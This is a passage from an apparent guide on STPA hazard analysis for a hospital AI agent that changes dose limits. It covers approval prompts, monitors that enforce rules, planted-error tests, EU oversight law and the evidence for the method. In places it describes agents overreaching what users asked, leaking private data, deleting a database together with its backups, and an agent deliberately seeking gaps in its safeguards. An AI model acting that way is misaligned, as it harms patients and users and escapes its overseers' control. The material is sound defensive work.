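The hospital should look at the slowest responses as well as the average, because an average can mislead, as the 12-minute mean did. Asking engineers whether they still check carefully is unlikely to help, because in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 people, participants' confidence barely varied between tasks, while how often they detected defects varied a lot.

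Planted errors can help distinguish whether an engineer is approving more changes because the agent has improved or because the engineer is checking less carefully, which Yu and colleagues could not do. If the engineer still catches as many planted errors as before, the agent has probably improved. If the engineer catches fewer, they are checking less carefully, even if every response arrives within 13 minutes.

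## Turning findings into design requirements and tests

The hospital now has a long list of ways its arrangement could hurt someone, but it has not yet changed anything in response. For each loss scenario, the team has to decide what must be true to prevent it, which person or component will ensure that, and how anyone would notice a failure.

### From scenario to test

For example, the engineer might approve a limit of 500 mg for drug C, believing that the agent is working on the test copy. The safety constraint is that a trial limit must not take effect in the live table. A requirement makes a person or component responsible for enforcing that constraint. Here, the prescribing software shall refuse any change to the live table from the agent's account during a test task. The test is an attempt to break this requirement. It should not involve patients, so the hospital needs a rehearsal system,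 a full duplicate with its own "live" table and no real orders.

Leveson and Thomas write constraints with "must" and keep "shall" for requirements. This distinction helps when a team later has to trade a system goal against a limit on how to reach it. When a number isn't known yet, they write "within TBD seconds" so that the gap stays visible. The hospital can use its timing test to fill in the missing numbers for late interventions.

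| | Wrong belief about the live table | Double undo | Late intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss scenario | The engineer approves a trial limit for drug C, thinking that the agent is on the test copy | The engineer and the agent both undo "the last change", and the second undo removes a correct limit | The engineer reaches the log entry for a faulty limit after a patient could have received the dose |
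| Unsafe action or combination | The engineer approves a change that contradicts the guidance [H-1] | Both undo when only the most recent change is faulty [H-1] | The engineer undoes a faulty change too late [H-1] |
| Safety constraint | A trial limit must not take effect in the live table | Undoing a faulty change must not alter any other limit | A raised limit must not stay in force for 20 minutes unless somebody has checked it against the guidance |
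| Requirement | During a test task, the software shall refuse changes to the live table from the agent's account. Every request shall show the table's name, supplied by the software | Every undo command shall name the change it reverses. The software shall refuse the command if that change is already gone or a later change has altered the same limit | If nobody has confirmed a raised limit after 15 minutes, the software shall restore the old one and cancel orders that relied on the new one |
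| Test on the rehearsal system | Send a change to the live table during a test task. Separately, show engineers requests whose text says "test" while the software's label says "live" | Run all sixteen combinations of undoing and correcting, in every order | Raise a limit at various hours and let nobody respond |
| Pass | The software refuses the change, and the engineers reject the mislabelled requests | Both limits are right whenever at least one party acts | The old limit is back and the orders are cancelled within 18 minutes |

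In the first column, the software could pass its half of the test while the engineers failed theirs, because a label on the screen has no effect if they don't read it. In the second column, the list of combinations from the analysis serves as the test plan. In one of the sixteen combinations, neither party acts and Tuesday's error still stays in the table, so the hospital needs a further requirement about whose job it is to act.

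The third column shows why a team should analyse its own remedies. "Restore the old limit" is a new control action, and it is unsafe when the raised limit was right and a patient needs the higher dose [H-2]. The hospital might still accept this remedy, but only after deciding how a doctor gets that dose in the meantime.

### The design choices

Leveson and Thomas want designers to eliminate a hazard where they can and to control it only where they can't. They call fixes that arrive late in development expensive and not very effective. Such fixes include adding redundancy or expecting operators to catch problems by following a procedure.

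For an agent, elimination usually means taking away authority. If the hospital's agent could only draft changes and the engineer applied them, it would not matter whether the agent had misunderstood an approval or disregarded the need for one. But the engineer would have to spend time entering forty limits after a large revision, the old limits would stay in force until that was done, and people mistype numbers too. It may be better to take away only the agent's authority to undo changes. This would prevent the double undo with almost no loss, since the engineer can undo changes anyway.

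Making actions reversible lets work go ahead without waiting for a person and reduces the harm when a correction comes late. But undoing a change cannot take back a dose that a patient has already had, and each way of reversing an action is another action that can go wrong, as the double undo shows. The means of recovery must also be out of the agent's reach. In the PocketOS case, the same call deleted both the database and its backups.

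Of these choices, only approval before action lets a person judge a change before it can cause harm. It works only as well as the approver's information and attention allow, and it also delays every correct change.

Stating intent and reading it back comes from aviation, where pilots repeat a clearance so that the air traffic controller can catch a mishearing. The engineer writes "start on the test copy", and the agent answers "I will change limits on the test copy only, and ask before I touch the live table". This takes seconds and could expose a misunderstanding before it matters. However, an agent can repeat an instruction perfectly and later lose it from its context or act differently. A read-back helps the engineer check what the agent has understood, but it is still the agent's own account, so the engineer needs another source for what the agent is about to do.

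That source is independent feedback, such as the prescribing software's comparison of the old and new limits. It corrects false beliefs on both sides, and it keeps working when the agent's reports are wrong. But somebody has to build it, protect it from changes in permissions and find time to look at it.

Giving each authority to one named holder prevents both gaps and overlaps. If only the engineer on duty may undo changes, the agent will not also try to undo them, and the engineer cannot assume that the agent will do it. But undoing a change then has to wait for one person, who may be asleep. The rule therefore needs a deputy and a time after which the deputy takes over. It also depends on a complete handover at each shift change.

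The last choice is what the agent does when nobody answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent pause instead of proceeding, and that the request make this clear. Pausing is sensible for most agents, but in the hospital it keeps the old limit in force, and that limit may be the dangerous one. It would be safer for the software to enforce the lower of the two limits until somebody decides. This would prevent overdoses but also block some doses that the guidance permits, so doctors would need a phone number to call.

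### Do more approvals make people careless?

The usual objection to approval steps is that people who must approve every action soon stop checking what they approve. Two studies support this, in addition to the evidence from code reviewers who approved more and more over seven months. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. These counts include only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how risky either practice is.

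Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people who got fewer prompts made worse decisions, so the number of prompts is not the whole problem. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model let 8 actions through and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 that overreached. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and then saw 10.9 prompts on average.

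People approved 40% of the overreach prompts in the first group, 46% in the second and 67% in the third. Selection could explain part of the 67%, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts from it. But across all overreaching actions, including those the rules settled, about 60% were still allowed in the third group, compared with 40% in the first.

The result needs some caution, partly because Yan recruited part of the third group later, without random assignment. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and participants may have wanted it. The session took about 11 minutes, too short to show the fatigue that builds up over months, so the objection may still be right about long-term use. But the experiment does undermine the idea that cutting the number of prompts is enough to make people careful with the rest.

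The information shown in a prompt seems to matter a good deal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless on their own. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only the file's history shows the problem. Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to judge twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

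| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

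Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from rearranging it is uncertain, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two interfaces. Even with the best interface, people approved about a quarter of all unsafe requests. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which should have made people more suspicious than they would be at work.

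For drug C, a request built this way would quote the engineer's morning instruction to start on the test copy, name the live table, and state that doctors on every ward will be able to order a hundred times the approved maximum. The prescribing software would have to write that text, because Hossain and colleagues use nothing from the agent's own description. Their volunteers spent about twice as long on careful requests as on bare ones, so the engineer's queue would grow unless the hospital sent fewer requests.

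### Choosing which actions need approval

The list of unsafe control actions already contains most of what the hospital needs to choose. For each thing the agent can do, the team can ask:

1. Does it appear in any unsafe action or combination? Reading the guidance and drafting a change do not, so the agent needs no approval for them.
2. Could software judge it? If the committee published its limits as data, the prescribing software could compare the numbers and refuse a mismatch.
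3. Could somebody reverse it before a loss? If so, a check afterwards may be enough, provided that the check passes the timing test.
4. Would the approver see enough to judge it? If not, asking gives the engineer the blame without giving the patient any protection. The team should improve the feedback or take away the authority.

Only what remains should go to a person. By these questions, the hospital could review lowered limits afterwards but should require approval before raising one, because alerts reveal only limits that are too low.

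*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar order, in which the system first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them, and leaves the rest to people. It sorts actions by reversibility and potential damage, and warns that the system blocks safe actions if the categories are too coarse, while categories that are too fine become a burden to keep up to date. *Let the Agent Do It?* also proposes that each request show whether the user can recover from the action, and that the system ask for extra confirmation when recovery is difficult.

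The team should settle the categories during the analysis rather than leave them to whoever is on call. In Yan's experiment, people who could set rules in advance set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the prompt appeared.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several shortcuts for approving an agent's actions, each with a weak point. "Always allow" ends the interruptions but silently widens what the agent may do. Automatic approval inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, works only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly, and the hospital's test copy shows how that can go wrong. Approving a whole plan replaces many small approvals, but the agent may change its plan afterwards. Screening each action for risk could combine few prompts with good security, but the paper found no product that used it.

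### Rules that software enforces

Doshi and colleagues propose using STPA to derive rules that would let software judge an action (Question 2). Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease for the same time as a work meeting. Although nobody has attacked the system and every tool works, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to the user's colleagues.

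Their process runs as follows:

1. Derive the losses from what the stakeholders value, as in ordinary STPA. For the user, one loss is a leak of private information.
2. Find the behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses matter enough, and write requirements. One is that notifications must leave out private information unless the user authorises it. Another is that the agent promptly tells all attendees about a change.
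3. Rewrite each requirement so that a program can check it. Privacy becomes a rule on data flows: event details are private to people who are not attending, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Notification becomes a rule on order: one email to every attendee must directly follow each change.
4. Sort the rules into four lists, according to whether the software should block, require or allow something, or ask the user.
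5. Label the tools and data with what a tool can do, how confidential the data is and how far to trust it. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes such annotations optional, and the proposal would make them compulsory. A label may also be "unsure", which can trigger a question to the user.
6. Have a program outside the agent check every tool call before it runs.

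The hospital's four lists might begin like this:

| List | What the software does | Hospital rule |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses | The agent changes the live table during a test task |
| Mustlist | Requires | A notice to the duty pharmacist follows every change to a limit |
| Allowlist | Lets through without asking | The agent reads the guidance or drafts a change |
| Confirmation | Asks a person | The agent raises a limit in the live table |

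Doshi and colleagues demonstrated part of this. They described the calendar agent, its tools and its labels in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and ordinary rescheduling was still possible. They still plan to build the program that would intercept real tool calls, run trials on real tools and measure how often users would face a question. The guarantee therefore covers only a model of the agent within the chosen bounds. It also assumes correct labels, so if somebody labels the title of the medical appointment "public", the rule will allow the agent to disclose it.

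The paper also uses a shortened version of STPA. The process it describes goes straight from losses to system behaviour, without a control structure or a list of unsafe control actions. Those missing steps would matter at the hospital. In the double undo, one command comes from the engineer and does not pass through the agent's tools, so a filter on the agent's calls could not block it. The rule about undoing has to be in the prescribing software, which receives both commands.

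Hossain and colleagues built and tested a monitor that enforces data-flow rules by recording which files an agent made from which others. It detected 89.2% of 120 points at which an action would have broken the user's restriction. When it could also block actions, including those it lacked the evidence to judge, one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

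*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), which shares a research grant with Doshi and colleagues' paper, argues that simple rules can enforce many of the requirements that can be stated precisely, without making agents less useful, but that other requirements still need a model's judgement. In the hospital, a rule can check that a limit equals a published number, but deciding whether a footnote about kidney disease applies to a given type of patient may require judgement.

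### Tests with people in the loop

The hospital has to plant errors in its engineers' work to find out whether they notice them, because software tests don't show this. It can base the errors on the loss scenarios. For example, a request might have "test copy" written above a label that reads "live", a report might give the number of updated limits as forty when the log shows thirty, or an approval from the previous shift might arrive after the guidance has changed.

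Each trial should record whether the engineer caught the planted error, how long that took, and how many correct changes the engineer rejected. An engineer who rejects everything will catch every planted error but also block every correct change. Hossain and colleagues also measured legitimate actions for this reason, as did Yan. Yan varied the order of actions so that the overreach did not cluster at the end of the day, and the hospital should vary the order too.

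A small test is weak evidence of a low miss rate. Engineers who catch 20 planted errors out of 20 could still be missing almost 14% of such errors, because a true miss rate of 14% would produce a clean run about one time in twenty. To support a miss rate below 5% with the same confidence, they would have to catch 59 in a row. Planted errors must also be rare enough that engineers don't expect them. If one request in 50 contains a planted error and engineers receive five requests an hour, 59 errors would take about 590 hours on call. The hospital can get an early estimate from a concentrated exercise on the rehearsal system, then plant errors at the slower rate to check whether the estimate holds in ordinary work.

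Testing has its own hazards. Leveson and Thomas cite Dan Montes, a US Air Force test pilot, who drew a separate control structure for flight tests because they create situations that normal flying does not. In the hospital, a planted error that an engineer approves must not reach a patient. The software therefore has to track which requests are planted, without showing the engineer, and discard them after the decision. Planted requests also delay the real ones behind them, so the hospital should stop planting them when the queue is long.

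In a short handover drill, the organiser holds back one of the messages when a shift ends with several changes pending. A few minutes later, they ask both engineers separately who can approve changes now and which pending changes already have approval, then compare the answers with the software's record. The drill fails if the two engineers name different people, or if either lists an approval that is not in the record. Asking the agent the same questions would show whether it can correctly identify who is on duty.

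To test response times, the hospital can place a faulty limit in the rehearsal system and let the alert go to the real on-call engineer, without warning and sometimes at night. It should time each stage of the response separately to find out what to fix. In a failed test that took 25 minutes, for example, 15 of them might have passed before the engineer's phone rang.

### What to watch, and when to reopen the analysis

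Every analysis rests on assumptions, and some will be false or will stop being true. Leveson and Thomas use these assumptions to derive leading indicators, which are measures that reveal a false assumption, ideally before a serious loss. The measures of an engineer's reviewing habits are leading indicators, and the hospital also needs some for the rest of the design.

| Assumption | Measure | Result that should prompt a review |
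|---|---|---|
| The agent stays on the test copy during tests | Attempts to change the live table that the software refused | Any at all, because the refusal worked but the agent misread or ignored its limits |
| The engineer and the agent know who undoes changes | Undo commands that the software refused | More than an occasional one |
| Somebody checks a raised limit in time | Limits that the software restored after 15 minutes | A rising number, or a cluster on certain shifts |
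| The engineer gets no more than five requests an hour | Requests in the busiest hour of each week | Repeatedly more than five |
| The committee's guidance is correct | Corrections that the committee issues after publication | Any that had already reached the table |

The first three measures count the times a safeguard worked, but each time it was the only barrier left.

Some events should reopen the analysis whatever the measures show. Leveson and Thomas say that planned changes, including new designs, uses and maintenance practices, must always go through a hazard analysis. For the hospital, these would include a new model version, new standing instructions, another tool or permission for the agent, a different on-call rota, and a type of drug that the table does not yet cover. An accident or a near miss should also reopen the analysis.

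The trace table shows what depends on what, so engineers can reopen the analysis without starting again. After a model update, the software still refuses a second undo, however the new agent behaves. The trials in which engineers judge the agent's requests need repeating, since the new model may write requests differently. A requirement that software enforces is therefore easier to maintain than one that relies on the agent's behaviour. This assumes that the hospital knows about the update, so its contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates or keep the version fixed.

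### What EU law asks

For some systems, human oversight will also be a legal duty in the European Union. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU AI Act, covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

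- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

The current hospital would struggle with the last of these, because nobody there has a way to halt the agent. Article 14 sets no response times or detection rates, though, so a provider could supply a stop button that people usually press too late. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of over-reliance, but a provider can support that awareness more easily than it can show that overseers catch errors.

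These duties do not apply yet. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 from 2 August 2026, the original date given in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. This date could apply to the hospital if the law treats its software as a medical device. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties take effect mostly come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

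## Judging how good an analysis is

A provider could meet Article 14's requirements with a poor hazard analysis, so the hospital needs its own way to judge the analysis. Suppose its medical director, who has never drawn a control structure, has to decide whether the agent may keep its access to the dose-limit table. The length of the analysis is a poor guide to its quality, because a team can fill in all four types of unsafe action for every command without learning much about the system.

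### What to check before accepting it

The director can make five checks without being an expert in the method.

| Check | How to carry it out | What could fail at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Every action has feedback | Ask what shows the controller that the action is needed, and what shows that it worked | The pharmacist can freeze ordering, but no alert reveals a limit that is too high |
| Every belief has a source | Ask where the belief comes from and what would correct it | The agent believes that it has approval, and nothing would correct it if it were wrong |
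| Every unsafe action has a context | Look for the actual conditions that make the action dangerous | "The engineer approves a change by mistake" gives no conditions |
| Every constraint has a test | Ask which result would count as a failure | "The engineer must review changes promptly" has no such result |
| The people who do the work took part | Ask for their names, and for something in the analysis that changed because of them | Only day-shift engineers attended, and nights run differently |

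The first two checks may reveal a gap in the hospital rather than a fault in the analysis. An analysis that records the pharmacist's missing alert and proposes a remedy is adequate in this respect.

Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google, writing for USENIX, a computing association, recommend a similar checklist from early cybernetics. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system and a way to observe its state. The pharmacist has a goal and a way to act, but cannot observe the limits.

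Checking every entry would mean repeating the analysis, so the director can check a random sample. If one entry in ten is faulty, a sample of ten has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of containing no faulty entries, and a sample of thirty has about a 4% chance. The director should trace some entries forwards from a scenario to its test, and others backwards from a requirement to its hazard. A requirement that traces back to no hazard may be left over from an older design.

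Software can find some wording problems. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* flags vague words such as "adequate" and "timely", and rejects claims that an analysis is "complete" or "certification-ready". But passing these checks shows only that the wording is right. For example, the requirement "The engineer must review each change within 13 minutes" is measurable, but it protects nobody if the engineer approves changes without reading them.

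The check on who took part is the easiest to satisfy on paper. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems, and the amount of consultation varied with time and access to experts:

- For a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, the lead author held a preliminary meeting with the developer and data scientist and relied mainly on a published paper.
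- For a system that learns to adjust insulin doses, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months.
- For tools that generate images from text, the lead author held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

The sepsis model leaves the final decision to a clinician. A developer can explain how the model produces a warning, but may not know what a clinician does after the fifth false alarm of the night. The hospital's director should therefore ask which groups took part in the analysis and which were missing.

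The director can also have somebody withhold the reports of a few past incidents from the team before the analysis starts, then check afterwards whether the team's scenarios cover them. If the agent is too new to have a history, the hospital could use mistakes from when people updated the table by hand.

### Does STPA find more than other methods?

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that it always finds more than the older methods, so a sceptical director would want independent evidence. What a study counts also matters, because a longer list of dangers may just contain more mistakes.

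*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) measured the accuracy of people's findings as well as their number. The study compared STPA with two other systems-based methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, and had participants apply the methods on two separate occasions. It measured whether people found the same risks the second time and how well their findings matched a reference set.

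The study used signal detection theory, which separates hits, misses and false alarms. Suppose the reference set has 50 risks. One analyst lists 60 risks, 30 of which are in the set, and another lists 30, 25 of which are in the set. The first analyst found more of the reference risks, but half of that list is false alarms, compared with a sixth of the second analyst's list.

STPA identified the most risks in the study, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, as were those of the other two methods. No difference between the methods was statistically significant. Hulme and colleagues still see merit in using such methods, provided that researchers improve them. The result gives the director reason to be wary of arguments that an analysis is good because it lists many risks.

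None of this compares STPA with failure-based methods. Two projects show how to do so more fairly than a case study where the STPA team already knows what an earlier team found. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems, including train doors and anti-lock brakes. The researchers compared how effectively and efficiently each technique identified software safety requirements, and how easy it was to understand and use. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Lynas and Haight assessed four methods, including STPA and a version of FMEA, on three cases of people working with automated or remotely controlled mining equipment.

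The mining cases are closer to the hospital because they involve both people and automation. Students are a reasonable choice for a controlled experiment, but their results may not apply to experienced analysts. Success at finding software requirements also would not show that a method can find why a person misreads an agent's report.

### What Google found in its own services

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a pilot that Google published in 2021. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months, and the defects they found led to the conclusion that an analysis done at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that conclusion is right, the effort was small relative to the benefit. But the conclusion was reached in hindsight, when it is easier to see which scenarios mattered.

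Falzone and Treynor Sloss give an example in their article for USENIX. Google sets quotas for how much computing capacity its internal services may use, and a program called a rightsizer lowers a service's quota when the service consistently uses less than it is allowed. One unsafe control action is lowering the quota below what the service needs. In 2021 the rightsizer received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, because other software had miscalculated it. The rightsizer then worked as designed and scheduled a large cut.

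The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage. Google's engineers had focused much more on the algorithm for adjusting quotas than on the information it received.

The hospital has the same two weaknesses. Its prescribing software will reliably enforce a limit even if the limit is wrong, and a waiting period before a change would be useless if the pharmacist didn't know a change was pending.

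Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analyses of some of Google's most complex systems took engineer-weeks each and found "hundreds of scenarios", which Google could address before they caused an outage. This is good evidence that STPA is practical for large software systems, but weaker evidence that it is better than the alternatives, because they don't say how many of those scenarios would have caused an outage, or what the same engineers would have found in the same time with another method. They also don't make clear whether the rightsizer was analysed before or after the outage.

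Google may not use the method exactly as its developers describe it. Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes adapting the pure approach to make it more practical and efficient for commercial software.

The skill has also been hard to spread. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a two-day workshop on control structures, in which seven participants modelled seven different systems. They made a solid start but had trouble choosing the right level of detail. Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. About half the people who registered for the first one came, and most of those who attended did not go on to analyse their own systems. The hospital should therefore ask whether anyone on its team has done this kind of analysis before, or has worked with someone who has.

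A small diagram can be useful. Holthaus says a typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, but shows one with only four in which the team immediately noticed missing feedback between two controllers. New teams often find such gaps before they list any unsafe actions.

### Aircraft, wingmen and drones

Google's cases mostly concern software controlling software. Three applications from aviation are closer to a person working with an agent.

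Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming, the STPA extension for several controllers working together, to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This supports the idea that analysts overlook some interactions unless the method prompts them to look. But any second analysis might find something new, especially when the analyst also developed the method. A stronger test would have one team use STPA-Teaming and another use ordinary STPA, with equal time and no access to the earlier results.

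Pennington's 2024 thesis used the coordination extension to study a human pilot flying with AI wingmen. It produced 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which led to 83 design considerations. Those numbers suggest that the method generates plenty of material for designers, but they do not show whether the considerations would make flying safer. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues continued this work in a 2025 journal article, *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*. Stensrud and colleagues cite the article as a demonstration that the method can model complex interactions between people and AI agents.

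Unlike the other two, Stensrud and colleagues had real operators to watch. Their five-day course in Norway had a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. They collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. Two of the sessions they describe took place on 1 February 2024, and one of those ended early because of strong gusts.

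These records are valuable because an analyst working only from a diagram might have dismissed the operators' alert overload and confusion over commands as unlikely. However, the researchers had already seen coordination problems on the course when they decided to apply the method, so the study shows that STPA-Coordination can organise such problems and turn them into proposals, but not that it would have predicted them.

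The study had no comparison group, and the paper does not give the number of operators. It concludes that the resulting constraints and training directly improved how well operators and drones worked together, but the results include no before-and-after measurements. The paper also claims a level of completeness that ad hoc methods could not achieve, although the study did not try one. Stensrud and colleagues are more cautious about simulators, warning that coordination learned there may not transfer to live operations, partly because simulators lack the time pressure and social stress of real work. The hospital's rehearsal system has the same limitation.

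Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues (2021), in *Teaming with industrial cobots*, also tried a STAMP-based analysis on a robot that works alongside people, but they were testing whether it was feasible. Although these studies make it reasonable to use the method on people and machines together, none of them measured whether it prevented accidents.

### Objections to the method

#### Analysts differ

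If two competent teams would give the director different lists, it is hard to know how much to trust either. Hulme and colleagues found weak to moderate reliability when they compared repeat analyses by the same person, which is troubling because two different analysts might agree even less.

Several analysts working on the same system can catch scenarios that one of them would miss. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individuals performed poorly, but that pooling each group's analyses significantly improved validity. Experts also judged that some of the apparent false alarms might be credible risks, so the reference list may have been incomplete. The study tested Net-HARMS, not STPA, but there is reason to expect a similar gain with STPA. If each of three analysts has a 40% chance of finding a given scenario,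 and they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 78% (1 − 0.6³). The gain is smaller if they trained together and overlook the same things.

#### Nobody can show that the list is complete

STPA has a complete set of categories for unsafe actions, but no complete list of the contexts in which an action could be unsafe. Harel objects that the method assumes engineers can identify most of the dangers at design time. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so engineers cannot check them all.

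Grouping states, as the hospital did with its 4,096 combinations, makes the search manageable but doesn't show that the analysts chose the right groups.

The hospital could at least estimate how many scenarios its analysis has missed, the way biologists estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and another, working separately, finds 30, of which 20 are also on the first list. The first team has found two-thirds of the second team's scenarios, so its 40 may be about two-thirds of a total of 60. Together the teams found 50, which would leave about 10 that neither found. If the lists had only 5 scenarios in common, the same calculation would give a total of 240, and the director should not accept either list. The estimate is usually too low, because scenarios that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other too.

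#### It gives no probabilities

A list of problems without probabilities gives the director limited help in deciding which to fix first. Leveson and Thomas's argument against failure probabilities is a good reason to distrust invented numbers, but not to avoid measuring what the hospital can.

The analysis can show which rates are worth knowing. Based on the timing test, the engineer would correct an estimated 34% of faulty limits too late. If six faulty limits reached the table each year, about two would stay there too long. For other scenarios, such as an agent that deliberately ignores its limits, the hospital has no usable rate, so it has to consider how bad the harm could be and how easily it can remove the opportunity for it.

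Even so, the objection is partly right. The director may ask whether the agent is safer overall than updating the table by hand. Answering that requires data on how often each arrangement goes wrong, which an STPA does not provide.

#### The diagram stands still

A control structure shows the system at the time it was drawn, but agents gain tools, engineers change shifts and links fail. Harel gives an example from Kandahar in 2001, where a battery change reset a GPS unit to its navigation mode, so it gave its own position instead of the target's. A diagram of the system would have looked the same before and after the reset, even though the coordinates passing along one of its arrows were no longer the target's.

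Harel addresses this by defining a limited number of operating scenarios in advance and having the system check, while it runs, that all its parts are working under the same one. If none of the scenarios fits the situation, the system allows only conservative actions. Harel acknowledges that this makes the analysis considerably more complex.

The hospital already does a simple version of this by requiring the software to refuse changes to the live table during a test task. Its rules for reopening the analysis also help, but they catch only changes that somebody notices or has thought to measure.

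#### An agent may not act in good faith

Much of the method's practical advice is for controllers that are trying to do their job but have a false belief or poor feedback. If the agent is trying to get around its limits, giving it better information could make matters worse, because it would also learn where the checks are.

The usual reply is that the worst-case rule covers anything the agent is able to do, whatever its reasons. This works well for specific powers, such as making unapproved changes, which the software can block.

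The analysis works less well for scenarios the analysts have missed. With an ordinary controller, a rare combination of circumstances that nobody listed will probably stay rare. An agent trying to get around a limit can search for that combination and bring it about, so small gaps in the analysis matter much more. The hospital should therefore have someone try to break its safeguards on purpose, with the same permissions as the agent. It should also remove powers the agent does not need, since that protects against routes nobody has thought of.

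### Language models as analysts

STPA involves a lot of repetitive writing, which makes a language model an attractive assistant. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool in which a model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The hospital's nine actions would produce 36 slots.

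This prevents the model from skipping a type, but the slots are only as complete as the control structure. If the model left the pharmacist out of that structure, no slot would mention freezing. Each slot also covers only one controller, so none of the 36 would prompt the model to consider what happens when the engineer and the agent both undo a change.

After the model has finished, eight automatic checks examine the result, and the tool blocks a PDF or email report while errors remain, unless an engineer records a reason to override the block. It also keeps a record of the model, settings and instructions behind each analysis. The researchers ran several tests:

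| Test | Result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Five models analysed an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone landing system | Between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system on average, depending on the model | Whether the longer lists contain more real dangers |
| 20 requests tried to provoke bad practice, such as inventing a safety standard | With 21 rules for good analysis in the prompt, the mean score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 | Whether the rules improve a full analysis that a team then uses |
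| Two pairs of models analysed the tool itself | The stronger pair covered all 8 rules for running such a tool, and the weaker pair 3 | Whether an expert would agree, since a keyword search decided what counted |

The second result is the most encouraging. A general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference, so the specific rules seem to have caused the improvement. But the same researchers wrote the rules and the scoring scheme, and the probes tested much the same habits that the rules address.

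In the first result, the same tool, given the same systems, listed about four times as many unsafe actions with one model as with another. This is why a hospital should not choose a model by the length of its output. Newer versions of all five models have since been released, so the spread may now be different.

Keyword counts are even less reliable. An early run suggested that the models covered the eight rules for running the tool only when given the full set of instructions. In a repeat with fixed settings, they covered six with no instructions and three with all of them. Lengthening the tool's description without adding components raised the count from three to eight. The paper itself reports both problems. A second model acting as judge agreed only moderately with the keyword search.

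When one of the models returned eight incomplete answers, the tool marked those slots "not applicable" and logged the problem. That is better than hiding it, but a director who sees "not applicable" would assume that somebody had considered the question.

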